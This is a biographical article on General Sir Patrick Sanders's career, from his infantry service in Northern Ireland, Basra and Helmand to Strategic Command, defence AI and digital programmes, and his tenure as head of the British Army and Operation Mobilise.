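# General Sir Patrick Sanders: his career from the Royal Green Jackets to head of the British Army

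## How did Patrick Sanders join the Army, and where did he serve up to 2012?

General Sir Patrick Sanders (born 6 April 1966) is a retired British Army officer who was Chief of the General Staff (CGS), the Army's professional head, from June 2022 to June 2024. The CGS reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff (CDS), the professional head of all the British armed forces, and Sanders never held that post. From 2019 to 2022 he ran Strategic Command, the organisation for capabilities that all three services share, such as cyber and intelligence. He joined the House of Lords in 2026.

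He came to those posts as an infantryman. A new infantry officer is a second lieutenant and leads a platoon of about thirty soldiers. He then rises through lieutenant and captain to major, the rank that commands a company of about a hundred. Above the company, rank and size of command go up together:

| Formation | Rough strength | Commander | When Sanders commanded one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 500 to 700 | Lieutenant colonel | 2005–2008 |
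| Brigade | 3,000 to 5,000 | Brigadier | 2009–2012 |
| Division | 10,000 or more | Major general | from 2015 |

A colonel ranks above a lieutenant colonel and below a brigadier, and usually works on the staff, planning and advising instead of commanding troops. Lieutenant generals and generals rank above major generals.

The dates in the last column come from Defence IQ's *Lieutenant General Patrick Sanders*, a conference company's speaker biography with the fullest list of his early postings. Speakers or their offices usually supply such biographies, so it is a guide to where he served but not an independent assessment of his performance.

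### Two commissions

Some accounts date Sanders's service from 1984 and others from 1986. His official government biography, *General Sir Patrick Sanders KCB CBE DSO ADC Gen*, has 1986, and so does Defence IQ's. The earlier date is right too, because the Army commissioned him twice. (A commission is the formal appointment that makes someone an officer.)

Sanders became a second lieutenant on probation in the Royal Green Jackets, an infantry regiment, on 23 September 1984, aged 18. He held an undergraduate cadetship, through which the Army supported students at university and expected them to serve afterwards. He went to the University of Exeter but left without a degree, and his probationary commission ended on 27 July 1985. He then trained at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, the Army's college for new officers, and rejoined the regiment.

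The London Gazette (1986), the official journal in which the government publishes officers' appointments, records the second start. Its supplement of 27 May lists the Sandhurst cadets who became second lieutenants on 12 April that year. The list continues on the next page, where Sanders appears under the Light Division, the group of regiments that included the Royal Green Jackets. He received a regular commission, the kind meant for a full career. Four of the six new Light Division officers took short service commissions, which ran for a fixed term.

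The Army evidently gave Sanders his service number, 520489, with the 1984 cadets, during his false start, and let him keep it when he came back. Most of the cadets on the 1986 list have numbers beginning with 522 or 523. The London Gazette (1984) names several other undergraduate cadets who became probationary second lieutenants on 23 September 1984, with numbers running from 520464 to 520497 in alphabetical order of surname. Sanders's number fits this order, between Pettifer's (520481) and Sutton's (520494).

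The difference is small, but it affects how people count his years of service. Sanders formally retired at the end of 2024, a little over forty years after the first commission and less than thirty-nine after the second.

### Northern Ireland

Sanders spent his early years with the Royal Green Jackets in Germany, Norway, Canada and Northern Ireland. He first served on operations in Northern Ireland, during the Troubles. This conflict between republican paramilitaries who wanted a united Ireland, loyalist paramilitaries who opposed them, and the British state lasted from the late 1960s to 1998. According to Defence IQ, he commanded troops in Crossmaglen and in west Belfast. Crossmaglen is a village in south Armagh, close to the Irish border. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) was so strong there, and roadside bombs so common, that the Army supplied its base largely by helicopter. West Belfast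 was a dense urban district where soldiers patrolled among people going about their day.

Some four decades later, in his first speech to the House of Lords, Sanders called Northern Ireland "the most demanding and complex soldiering I have experienced", and also the most frightening, even though he had since fought in Basra and Helmand. Forces News' *'Most frightened I've ever been'* reported the speech in December 2026.

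The reason he gave was partly legal. Soldiers worked under criminal law and with "police primacy", against opponents who thought of themselves as fighting a war. In a war, the law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack enemy fighters simply for being enemy fighters. But the British government treated the paramilitaries as criminals, so a soldier in Armagh could use only the force that was reasonable to prevent a crime or make an arrest, and a court could try him for murder if he misjudged it. Police primacy, the policy from the later 1970s, put the Royal Ulster Constabulary in charge of security, with the Army in support. A lieutenant in his early twenties therefore had to decide in seconds whether he faced a gunman or a bystander, knowing that a judge might later examine the decision at length.

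The legal position is on record, but the account of how it felt on patrol rests on the word of Sanders, who was arguing for changes to a bill on the legacy of the Troubles. He said correctly that more British military personnel died in Northern Ireland than in Iraq and Afghanistan combined: 179 died in Iraq and 457 in Afghanistan, while paramilitaries alone killed more than 700 in Northern Ireland. He also said he served "at the height of the Troubles", which is less accurate. The worst year was 1972, when Sanders was six and nearly 500 people died on all sides. By the late 1980s about a hundred people or fewer died each year, although south Armagh remained one of the most dangerous places in Europe for a British soldier.

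### The Balkans and Baghdad

Sanders served in Kosovo in 1999, the year a NATO bombing campaign forced Serbian troops out of the province and an international force moved in. In 2001 he served in Bosnia, where NATO troops were still keeping the peace after the war of 1992–95. According to his official biography, he commanded on operations in both places. He did not become a lieutenant colonel until 2003, so he cannot have led anything larger than a company in either.

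In 2002 he became chief of staff of 1st Mechanised Brigade. A brigade's chief of staff runs its headquarters, turning the brigadier's intentions into a plan, writing the orders and keeping the battalions, guns, engineers and supplies on the same timetable. The Army gives the job to majors it expects to rise further. According to Defence IQ, the post took him to Oman and Kosovo, which would make Kosovo a second deployment.

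After his promotion to lieutenant colonel in 2003, Sanders went to Baghdad as a strategic planner and political-military adviser to the American general commanding Combined Joint Task Force 7, the headquarters that directed coalition troops in Iraq from June 2003 to May 2004. At the time, the occupation had both a military commander and a civilian administrator, and the insurgency was growing. An adviser in this position helps the commander judge the political effects of military action, such as which local leaders an operation will alienate, and the military effects of political decisions, such as what the civilian authority's next decree will mean for troops on the street. Neither biography records what advice Sanders gave or whether anyone took it. He left in 2004 to teach at the Staff College, which trains officers for senior jobs.

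### Basra, 2007

In 2005 Sanders took command of 2nd Battalion, The Royal Green Jackets. On 1 February 2007 the Army merged the regiment with three others to form The Rifles, and his battalion became the new regiment's 4th Battalion (4 RIFLES). Within months he took it to Basra, the largest city in southern Iraq.

British troops had held Basra since the invasion of 2003, but by the summer of 2007 they controlled little of it, and Shia militias dominated the streets. The strongest militia was the Mahdi Army, which followed the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr. The militias fired rockets and mortars at the British bases so persistently that historians speak of a siege. The two main bases were the airport outside the city and Basra Palace, a former residence of Saddam Hussein in the city itself. The palace was harder to hold because food, fuel and ammunition had to come by road through districts where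 the militias could watch every convoy. 4 RIFLES, with other units attached, garrisoned the palace until the British gave it up at the start of September 2007.

The incident that Sanders has described in most detail took place on the night of 28 June 2007. In *Regaining the initiative*, an article published on the government's website in March 2021, he wrote that he was at a junction codenamed Orange 13, where his soldiers were securing a route for a logistics convoy. A bomb caught four of them a few yards away. Moments later he saw a rocket-propelled grenade coming towards his group in "deceptively slow flight". It struck the road, ricocheted and passed over their heads. Everyone was focused on finding the missing soldiers, but at the back of their minds, he wrote, they also worried that "we had lost the initiative."

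To soldiers, the side with the initiative decides where and when the next thing happens, and the other side responds. A resupply convoy through a hostile city gives up much of that choice before it sets off, because it has to come, it has only so many routes, and the troops protecting it must stand at particular junctions while it passes. The attackers can wait for them there. Once the bomb has gone off, the defenders have even less freedom. They will not leave missing comrades behind, so they stay where the enemy has chosen to fight while he prepares the next shot. Courage and good shooting can get them out, but they are still reacting to the enemy.

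Sanders's lesson was that soldiers will sooner or later find themselves in such a fight, and that those in charge must give them the means to seize the initiative. (By 2021 he was applying the same idea to Britain's position in the world, as part of an argument for reform.)

He did not say in the article what became of the four. Three British soldiers died in a bomb attack in Basra that day. The rest of the scene, including the path of the grenade and what people were thinking, depends on his memory fourteen years later. In the Lords he spoke of surviving "an RPG strike". If he meant this night, the phrase is a little strong for a grenade that missed, but he may well have meant another occasion, since his battalion was under attack for months.

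Wider events support what he said about the initiative. That summer the British negotiated with a Mahdi Army leader they held prisoner, and agreed to release detainees in return for fewer attacks. In 2016 the official inquiry into the war, under Sir John Chilcot, found it humiliating for Britain that a deal with a militia targeting its troops had come to look like the best option. A battalion commander did not make that policy, but the men at Orange 13 were protecting the supply line of an army that the militias knew was leaving the city.

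Sanders received the Distinguished Service Order in 2008 for his service in Iraq, and he later called his tours there "very, very searing".

### Helmand, 2011–12

After handing over command of 4 RIFLES in 2008, Sanders set up a new staff post in the Ministry of Defence, Colonel Army Strategy. In August 2009 he took command of 20th Armoured Brigade in Germany. He led the brigade to southern Afghanistan in October 2011, where its headquarters became the headquarters of Task Force Helmand.

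Task Force Helmand was the British-led force in Helmand province, within the NATO mission. British brigades took turns leading it, each for about six months. Sanders's force covered a smaller area than its predecessors because the United States Marines had arrived in strength and taken over the north and south of the province. The British kept the more populated centre, around the provincial capital, Lashkar Gah, and the farming districts of Nad-e Ali and Nahr-e Saraj. NATO had decided in 2010 to hand responsibility for security to the Afghan army and police by the end of 2014, so the brigade had to fight the Taliban while training the Afghans who would replace it.

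Homemade bombs were the main danger in Afghanistan. On 6 March 2012 one destroyed a Warrior armoured vehicle and killed six British soldiers, Britain's heaviest loss to a single enemy attack in the war. Sanders told the Lords that he had walked over such bombs himself and that "only luck" had saved him. He was appointed CBE in 2012 for his service in Afghanistan.

Since retiring, Sanders has returned to the question of whether the effort in Helmand achieved anything lasting. In Forces News' *We don't celebrate defeats*, an interview given four years after the 2021 withdrawal, he distinguished what soldiers did on the ground from what governments did with it. He regretted none of the tactical actions he saw or took part in, because he had seen "how much hope we gave local Afghans", but he said that at the strategic level "we let them down".

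He thought the first great error was leaving the Taliban out of the political settlement after the coalition overthrew them in 2001. They were bound to have some part in the country's future, and excluding them made it likely that they would come back by force. Lakhdar Brahimi, the United Nations diplomat who chaired the conference that produced the settlement, has also called the exclusion a mistake.

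Sanders's account of how the campaign ended is easier to dispute. He argued that the small Western presence left after the combat mission gave Afghans enough time to build their own institutions and required little of the allies. In his view, the allies threw this away when they announced an end date and negotiated with the Taliban "over the heads of the Afghan government". The last charge fits the February 2020 agreement, which the United States and the Taliban signed without the Afghan government. But when Sanders said there were "no casualties" in those years, he can only have meant Western troops in combat. Two British airmen died in a helicopter crash in Kabul in October 2015, and Afghanistan's president, Ashraf Ghani, said in January 2019 that more than 45,000 members of the Afghan security forces had been killed since he took office in 2014. The small presence may have required little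 of Britain, but it was not holding Helmand, the province Sanders's brigade had fought for. Sangin, the district where British forces had suffered some of their worst losses, fell to the Taliban in March 2017, nearly three years before the agreement.

His two judgements are also somewhat in tension. In the same interview he said that "we certainly made mistakes at every level", including his own, but he named only political and strategic ones. A brigadier in Helmand did not choose the war's aims or its end date, but he did decide which villages to hold and when an Afghan unit was ready to take one over. The Taliban's return tested decisions of that kind, and Sanders has not said which of his own he would now make differently.

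## How did he rise to Strategic Command, and what did he do there?

After Helmand, Sanders spent three years in staff posts, close to the people who decide where armed forces are sent. In 2012 he went to Washington as the CDS's liaison officer to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. He worked in the Pentagon for their chairman, according to *General Sir Patrick Sanders KCB CBE DSO*, a speaker biography from the London arms fair DSEI. A liaison officer of this kind explains each country's thinking to the other before either settles its policy, and in 2012 the two countries were working out how quickly to leave Afghanistan.

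In March 2013 he became Assistant Chief of the Defence Staff (Operations) at the Ministry of Defence. The holder of this post briefs ministers on current operations and turns their decisions into instructions for the Permanent Joint Headquarters at Northwood, which runs British operations overseas, but commands no troops. The public first saw much of Sanders in February 2014, when floods covered the Somerset Levels and parts of the Thames Valley. He attended COBRA, the government's emergency committee, and led the military response. The armed forces help at home only when the civil authorities ask, so the job was largely to match troops and vehicles to requests for sandbagging, evacuation and checks on flood defences.

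Sanders returned to command in April 2015 as head of 3rd (United Kingdom) Division, the armoured force the Army would send to a major war. Its brigades had taken turns in Iraq and Afghanistan for a decade, and its headquarters now had to practise fighting several brigades at once against an enemy with tanks and aircraft. In December 2016 he became a lieutenant general and Commander Field Army, responsible for preparing nearly all the Army's deployable troops, though other headquarters commanded them once they deployed. The Field Army sent the first British-led NATO battlegroup to Estonia in 2017.

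It is hard to credit Sanders with particular changes in either command, because both trained for tasks set by the government and the Army's headquarters. A few months after he left, the Army grouped its cyber, intelligence and information units into a new 6th Division. This reorganisation fits the ideas he took to his next post, but his successor announced it, and Sanders's role in designing it is not public.

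### From Joint Forces Command to Strategic Command

On 6 May 2019 Sanders became a full general and took over Joint Forces Command. The government had created it in 2012, on the advice of the businessman Lord Levene, to manage services that the Navy, Army and RAF all need but are reluctant to fund. An admiral with a tight budget, for example, will usually protect a frigate before a field hospital or a shared data network. The new command gave these shared services an advocate of the same rank as the service chiefs. The Ministry of Defence (2012) also expected it to save money.

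A review in 2018 recommended a larger role. UK Strategic Command's *Joint Forces Command to Strategic Command, the journey* (2019) lists the additions, which included leadership in cyber and the development of capabilities across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Penny Mordaunt, then Defence Secretary, announced the change in July 2019. Her reason, in the UK Defence Journal's *Joint Forces Command renamed Strategic Command*, was that hostile states and groups were operating "below the threshold of war", in what soldiers call the grey zone. The new name took effect on 9 December 2019. (The American command of the same name controls nuclear weapons. The British one did not.)

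At the command's first conference, the defence minister James Heappey said that the old command had "focussed on jointery, whereas Strategic Command's focus is integration" (UK Strategic Command, *Inaugural Strategic Command RUSI Conference*, 2020). Under jointery, the services buy their equipment separately but fight together, and liaison officers make up for incompatible radios. Integration means designing equipment to work together, so that a ship's radar, a satellite and a soldier's tablet can share data from the day they enter service.

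Sanders's command covered Defence Intelligence, the special forces, military cyber units, the Permanent Joint Headquarters, medical services, logistics support and overseas bases. It also included Defence Digital, the Ministry of Defence's information technology organisation. But the joint headquarters and the special forces took their orders for operations from the Chief of the Defence Staff and ministers.

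His authority over the three services was weaker than his title suggested. Andrew Curtis, a retired air commodore, pointed out the problem before the new command existed, in *Joint Forces Command to Become Strategic Command*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. The service chiefs had their own budgets for developing their forces and supplied the command's people, and Curtis thought they were unlikely to give up authority willingly. He also expected friction with the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, whose job overlapped with the new commander's. He wrote that "little will change" without real effort at the top of the ministry.

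### The threat and multi-domain integration

Sanders set out his view of the threat in the March 2021 article that opens with the ambush in Basra. He argued that Britain was losing the initiative to Russia and China, as his convoy escort had lost it to the militias. While the West spent its strength on wars like Iraq, he wrote, China had pursued "a strategy of winning without fighting" and Russia had used disinformation alongside force. He warned that Britain might one day find that it had given in before anyone fired a shot.

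He returned to the theme at the DSEI arms fair that September. In *UK Strategic Commander DSEI 2021 Speech*, Sanders (2021) also warned that both countries were pairing new technology with new ways of fighting, as Germany had done with Blitzkrieg. He said that the Chinese military now regarded information systems, rather than massed forces, as the centre of gravity in war, which means that an attacker may not need to destroy an army if it can cut off the army's information and communications.

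His answer was multi-domain integration, which means making forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace work as one, together with other parts of government and allies. In the article, a soldier on the battlefield draws on satellite surveillance and cyber defences, then chooses between a swarm of drones and a long-range missile from a ship or aircraft. Today that request might pass through several headquarters and incompatible networks. Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and Sanders believed the side that completed this sequence faster would win.

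In the DSEI speech, Sanders also described what integration would mean short of war, in escalating steps. The armed forces would first send targeted messages through social media and counter hostile campaigns there, sometimes using third parties. They might next try to "generate social reaction 'on the ground'". Then would come what he called "precision soft strike", such as disrupting a military supply chain, which Britain might or might not admit to. The last step would be to destroy selected targets at extreme range. He wanted commanders to be able to rehearse these operations in simulated environments, since some would take years to plan.

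The second step is hard to reconcile with his complaint about Russia. His own command's plan for the decade, *The Strategic Command Strategy*, includes "invoking social reaction in adversarial states to our advantage". This could be done respectably, for example by giving people true information that their rulers hide, but Sanders did not tell his audience which methods he would rule out.

### The digital backbone and the people to run it

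All of this depended on moving data, so the ministry planned a "digital backbone" of common networks, cloud computing and data standards to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Strategy for Defence*, published in May 2021, promised that the backbone would be "secure, singular, modern". At DSEI, Sanders divided the work into building resilient networks, putting the data in order, providing cloud computing at several levels of secrecy, and writing software quickly through a new centre called the Digital Foundry. The command aimed for the backbone to be "revolutionising the way we work" by 2025.

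He also thought the armed forces had the wrong mix of people. He said officers received no joint education until they had served 15 to 20 years, but integration needed people who understood all five domains, even in junior ranks. He wanted coding to count as a core skill like weapon handling, and computer scientists to have the same standing as front-line fighters. "I have more need of Q, than I do 007 or M," he told the arms fair, referring to the inventor who equips James Bond. The trade news site Army Technology reported that in May 2021 he had appealed for full-time and part-time cyber recruits and proposed a digital academy to train them.

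The Stack, a technology news site, reported that he also called that month for equipment to be bought through "a two-speed acquisition system", because a process designed for buying warships over twenty years cannot handle software that needs updating every few weeks.

### The case for AI

Sanders made his fullest argument for artificial intelligence at the command's second annual conference, on 26 May 2021. "AI will compress decision timeframes from minutes to seconds", he said in a passage printed by Army Technology, and attacks would also grow in scale. He argued that people would need AI of their own to defend themselves against AI-enabled cyberattacks, disinformation, drone swarms or missiles.

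This claim is well founded for missiles, and it was not new. Royal Navy ships have carried the Phalanx gun since the 1980s. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself, because a sailor would be too slow. Cyberattacks can also happen too fast for a human defender to respond. Disinformation is a weaker example, because a government that spots a false story quickly still has to decide how to answer it.

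Sanders exaggerated when he described machines making "thousands of manoeuvres per second at hypersonic speeds". A missile at five times the speed of sound travels less than two metres in a thousandth of a second, which is hardly enough distance for a manoeuvre. The number makes sense only as a total for a very large swarm, or for attacks made purely in software.

He announced that the ministry would publish an AI strategy that summer and set up a Defence AI Centre. The strategy would have three principles, which The Stack listed:

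- adopting and exploiting AI for defence "at scale";
- strengthening Britain's defence and security industry and research for "global leadership";
- shaping the development of AI worldwide to "support security, stability and democratic values".

At DSEI he named five military uses of what he called "narrow AI" (systems built for particular tasks): autonomous systems, swarming, cyber defence, decision support and intelligence processing. He did not want "computers in command". That position is hard to maintain when a defence has to react faster than a person can think, because the commander must then decide in advance, by choosing the rules under which the machine may act. Phalanx works this way over open sea, where little else behaves like a missile. Such rules are harder to set for a drone swarm over a town, where the machine must tell fighters from bystanders.

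To show how far the armed forces had fallen behind industry, Sanders told the arms fair that the computer in a self-driving car had 800 times the processing power of the F-35 fighter's, the most advanced on any military platform. The comparison seems to come from Christian Brose, a former US Senate aide whom he mentioned in the same speech. Nvidia advertised its Pegasus car computer at 320 trillion operations a second, and Brose gives the F-35's as 400 billion, which does make a ratio of 800. But Nvidia was counting the simple, low-precision sums that neural networks use, so the ratio is a poor guide to how well either computer would do the other's job. Sanders also said the car had more sensors than any military platform, which is wrong on any ordinary count, since the sonar of an Astute-class submarine alone has thousands of underwater microphones.

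### What became of the programme

The Ministry of Defence published its AI strategy, due in the summer of 2021, on 15 June 2022, two days after Sanders became CGS. Under the strategy, the Defence AI Centre led on research and technical matters, while a separate unit set policy. That July the centre was holding workshops and planning to expand, according to Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre* (2022).

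The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, made the first thorough check on the backbone. Its report, *The Digital Strategy for Defence* (2022), covered the period up to the end of June 2022, so it described the backbone more or less as Sanders left it. *The Digital Strategy for Defence* found the strategy sound and the support from senior leaders strong, but the ministry had no complete plan for carrying it out and could not show whether it was on course. Of Defence Digital's five largest programmes with public ratings, three were amber and two were red, the rating for projects that look unachievable. Defence Digital had hired 42 of the 151 specialists it most needed, partly because the ministry could not match private pay. The auditors called the 2025 target "ambitious".

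They also found something close to what Curtis had predicted. The ministry's chief information officer, who ran Defence Digital inside Sanders's command, was responsible for all defence technology but directly controlled only £2.7 billion of the £4.4 billion spent on it each year. Digital chiefs elsewhere in defence distrusted Defence Digital's record, which encouraged them to keep or build separate systems, and an integrator could do little about that by persuasion alone.

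Early in the target year, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) reported "a gap between the department's rhetoric and the reality" and said the ministry too often treated AI as a novelty. Parallel Parliament's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025) records the committee's spokesman telling the Commons, as he presented the findings, that the backbone was behind schedule and that MPs still did not know where the AI centre was based. The centre was run by a one-star officer, the equivalent of a brigadier, which is a modest rank for a technology on which Sanders thought military advantage would depend.

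By February 2026 the backbone had common standards and a website where project teams could find them. Yet Defence Digital's *Building on the progress of the past year and moving forward* (2026) described work still under way "to define a clearer north star", with many old systems remaining. Funding has since grown. The Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer*, from August 2026, lists £5.5 billion for the backbone, £1.8 billion for a "digital targeting web" that will use the backbone to link sensors to weapons, and over £200 million for AI.

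The AI centre still exists, and in June 2026 the Defence Secretary, the CDS and other leaders announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce alongside it in the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). The taskforce covers intelligence, the electromagnetic environment, planning and swarms, three of which were on Sanders's list in 2021. They also promised a new approach to AI, better-organised data and a revised skills framework. Sanders's diagnosis still largely applies, partly because the ministry has been slow to act on it.

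Strategic Command was renamed Cyber and Specialist Operations Command at the start of September 2025. Hockenhull (2025), in *General Sir Jim Hockenhull's DSEI 2025 Keynote Speech*, presented it as a military command alongside the Navy, Army and RAF. It kept the special forces, the joint headquarters, the overseas bases and a share in running the National Cyber Force, the offensive cyber organisation that Sanders had helped to build up with the intelligence agency GCHQ. It also gained authority over targeting across defence. However, the ministry's digital teams and the AI centre moved to the National Armaments Director Group, which buys and maintains equipment. The command's innovation unit, jHub, went to a new agency in the same group, according to techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025). Sanders had wanted one commander to be responsible for both integration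 and the network that makes it possible, but the reform separated them.

### Ships, tanks and soldiers

The programme meant cuts elsewhere. Joint Forces News' *UK Integrated Review* (2021) noted that many commentators expected "drastic implications" for conventional forces before the government published its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy in March 2021. The defence plan that followed cut the target for the regular Army from 82,000 to 72,500. RUSI's *Strategic Command Conference 2021 Delegate Pack* (2021), the programme for Sanders's May conference, described the trade as investment in "sunrise capabilities" at the expense of "sunset" ones.

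Critics objected that the cuts were going ahead with no certainty that the replacements would arrive. In November 2021 Boris Johnson told MPs that the days of big tank battles in Europe were over. Tobias Ellwood, then chair of the Defence Committee, replied that cyber weapons cannot hold ground. Three months later Russia sent armoured columns towards Kyiv.

Sanders had replied at DSEI that counting the Navy's hulls, the RAF's squadrons and the Army's soldiers would preserve an industrial-age force that was "costly, exquisite and vulnerable to being defeated in detail", which means destroyed piece by piece. He said advantage would come from the ability to "sense, understand and orchestrate" faster than the enemy. Ripley (2021), in *Head of UK Strategic Command lays out new vision of military power*, reported him as saying that advantage would come from AI and machine learning, but in the speech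 AI was one part of a system that also needed sensors, networks and weapons. Sanders did not dismiss numbers altogether. He thought cheap autonomous machines would supply them, giving Britain a "larger, more capable and more affordable force". In March he had called ships, armoured vehicles and aircraft critical to Britain's commitments to its allies.

The war in Ukraine has provided evidence for both sides. Drones have become as important as Sanders expected, and the House of Commons Defence Committee found that Ukraine uses AI to analyse battlefield data and to guide some drones when jamming cuts off their pilots. But much of that AI was still in a limited or supporting role, and a force built for the grey zone could not sustain the war's losses of soldiers or its use of shells. Britain gave up some of its older military capabilities years before the new ones were ready. As head of the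 Army, Sanders himself later argued for more land power.

Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, warn that rapid investment in military AI without mandatory testing and openness about how the armed forces use it could weaken the security it is meant to provide. They also point to Britain's dependence on American technology, which is in tension with the "global leadership" in Sanders's second principle. Sanders admitted in 2021 that Britain's third place in an international AI ranking hid "a huge gap" behind the United States and China. In his speeches, he spoke much more about the danger of falling behind than about the danger of fielding a system that fails.

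### The contest for Chief of the Defence Staff

General Sir Nick Carter was due to step down as CDS in late 2021, and Sanders was among the candidates to succeed him. According to press reports that October, based on unnamed sources, the Ministry of Defence preferred Sanders because of his cyber expertise. The decision was the Prime Minister's, however, and Johnson chose Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, the head of the Royal Navy. Radakin took over at the end of November, the first sailor in the post for almost twenty years. In February 2022 the government named Sanders as the next head of the Army.

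## What did he do as head of the Army, and why did he clash with the government?

Ben Wallace, the Defence Secretary, announced Sanders's appointment as head of the Army on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The ministry credited Sanders with a key role in the Integrated Review and the defence plan that followed it (Dunton, 2022, *Defence secretary names new chief of general staff*). That plan cut the Army. When Sanders took over from General Sir Mark Carleton-Smith on 13 June, the biggest land war in Europe since 1945 was in its fourth month.

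### Discipline in the first week

Within days Sanders stopped 3rd Battalion, The Parachute Regiment (3 PARA), from deploying to Bosnia and Kosovo. A video had circulated that seemed to show paratroopers at an orgy with a civilian woman in Merville Barracks, Colchester, and there had been disciplinary incidents on Swift Response, a training exercise with allies. Forces News' *Paratroopers pulled from NATO duty in Balkans after alleged sex tape scandal* reported that about 300 people were due to go to the Balkans.

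Guernsey Press (2022) reported that the Royal Military Police had found no crime, so Sanders was judging whether he could rely on the battalion. In a letter quoted by Task & Purpose, he wrote that he was "not prepared to risk the NATO mission" or the Army's reputation. The ban also affected soldiers who had done nothing wrong, which is the usual objection to punishing a whole unit.

Sanders's letter is dated 16 June, and the regiment's colonel commandant, a senior officer who acts as its figurehead, wrote that Sanders had made the decision as CGS. Some accounts date the decision to 7 June, six days before he had the authority to make it, but that was the day The Times first reported the video.

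He was gentler with soldiers who were struggling. Sanders spoke publicly about his own mental health difficulties and urged others to "take the risk, put your hand up, ask someone for help", according to *Stepping down*, a Forces News review of his term. Soldiers often fear that asking for help will end their careers, and a general who asked for help and still reached the top is good evidence that it need not.

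### The June 2022 speeches

On 16 June Sanders also sent a message to all his soldiers. He wrote that theirs was the generation that had to prepare "to fight in Europe once again" and that the Army had to be capable of "defeating Russia in battle". The Week's *Will Britain have to fight Russia?* reported that the BBC, which had seen the message, called it a "rallying cry".

He made the full case on 28 June at RUSI's annual Land Warfare Conference in London. "This is our 1937 moment," he said, as quoted in Forces News' *Army chief*. He said Britain was not at war but could be drawn into one if it failed to contain Russia. He quoted a 1937 article in which Bernard Montgomery, then an unknown brigadier, urged the Army to drop habits it kept only because they were old.

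The comparison with 1937 suited a head of the Army because Britain was then rearming but put the Army behind the Royal Air Force and the Navy. Three years later, the Germans drove the Army's underprepared force out of France. In other ways the comparison is loose. Germany had not yet invaded a neighbour in 1937 and was growing stronger each year, while by June 2022 Russia was losing men and tanks in Ukraine faster than it could easily replace them.

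Sanders wanted Russia to know that it could not win "a quick localised victory" against NATO. At the time, NATO had only small multinational forces in the Baltic states. Russia might have seized a strip of territory within days and then dared the allies to start a much larger war to get it back. To rule that out, NATO needed troops who could arrive before the land was lost. Sanders therefore launched a readiness programme, Operation Mobilise, with four parts, which the UK Defence Journal printed in his own words:

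- **Readiness.** The Army would train more for urban combat and for infantry, armour and artillery fighting together. It would rebuild its stockpiles and reconsider the system under which it pooled most vehicles centrally instead of leaving them with the units that used them.
- **Equipment.** It would try to speed up the purchases in Future Soldier, its 2021 modernisation plan, especially long-range artillery, air defence and electronic warfare.
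- **Doctrine.** It would work out how to fight on particular ground, in line with NATO's war plans.
- **Structure.** Sanders was prepared to reorganise the Army if that made it better at fighting in Europe.

According to Forces News' *Operation MOBILISE*, Sanders warned of the "tyranny of and" (the Army's habit of adding tasks without dropping any) and said some things would have to stop.

### What Operation Mobilise delivered

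By spring 2023 the programme had changed. In *Mobilising the British Army*, Major General Charles Collins, Sanders's Assistant Chief of the General Staff, listed five aims, which now included supporting Ukraine, meeting NATO's new requirements for 2024 and getting more out of the Army's existing resources. Collins's post gave him reason to defend the programme, but he acknowledged that the Army had begun it short of air defence, long-range artillery, drones and electronic warfare, with ammunition stocks based on "outdated assumptions" and only 40 per cent of the organisational changes in Future Soldier carried out.

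Sanders gave his own progress report in June 2023, which the Army summarised in *One year on and we are rising to the challenge* (2023). The Army had trained more than 17,000 Ukrainians in Britain and had nearly 6,000 soldiers in Europe. It had also committed over £100 million to long-range precision weapons and almost £200 million to surveillance. Sanders also announced the reorganisation he had hinted at a year earlier. The 3rd Division, which he had once commanded, would concentrate on major war under NATO's British-led corps headquarters. The 1st Division would become a headquarters able to run its own land operations, with the airborne brigade under it.

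In early 2024 the Army sent 16,000 troops to Steadfast Defender, NATO's largest exercise since the Cold War. *Army's top Brass Turns Out in Force*, from the British Army, presented the deployment as proof that Mobilise had worked.

It is only partial proof. NATO planned the exercise long in advance, so it showed that the Army could move a large force to a timetable, which is easier than moving one in a crisis. The training of Ukrainians was a success, but it began with an offer from Boris Johnson, and Britain would probably have done it under any CGS. The reorganisation was more clearly Sanders's own work. In February 2024, the House of Commons Defence Committee's report *Ready for War?* found that the armed forces could still deploy at short notice, but were too busy to train enough for high-intensity war.

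Equipment was furthest behind. In June 2023 Sanders had promised more than £35 billion of new equipment over ten years, replacing 35 of the Army's 38 main types. Seven months later, according to *British Army only has confirmed funding for 18% of equipment plan* (Galer, 2024), he told an industry conference that only 18 per cent of the Army's £44 billion equipment plan, about £8 billion, had confirmed funding. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that the British Army would be the most lethal in Europe by the end of the decade.

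### Did he change his mind about land power?

Nine months before the RUSI speech, as head of Strategic Command, Sanders told an arms fair that battlefield advantage "will not come from platforms" and that it was a mistake to focus on the strength of the regular Army. He said war would be "more about drones and missiles, than manned platforms". Reaction's *NATO's Cold War strategy reboot will cost big bucks* quotes him as saying at RUSI that land would be "the decisive domain" and that technology "does not eliminate the relevance of combat mass"; he added that "you can't cyber your way across a river".

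The war had produced new evidence. Sanders pointed to artillery battles that would have emptied the combined stockpiles of several NATO countries, according to a favourable account of the speech in UnHerd (2022). Few people in Britain had planned for shell use on that scale in 2021. This is a good argument for more ammunition, guns and air defence, but a weaker one for more soldiers, because another 9,000 people would not help an army that had run out of shells.

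Sanders's change of job explains more of his shift in emphasis. In *Defence Secretary Speech at RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2022*, Wallace (2022) recalled that Sanders, then a major general, had told RUSI in 2015 that all conflicts were "ultimately resolved" on land and that without hard power such as an army division, "soft power is simply bluff". Sanders argued for land power in 2015, for networks and data when he ran them in 2021, and for land power again in 2022. He also tied his argument about troop numbers to his office, calling it "perverse" for a CGS to argue for a smaller Army during a land war in Europe.

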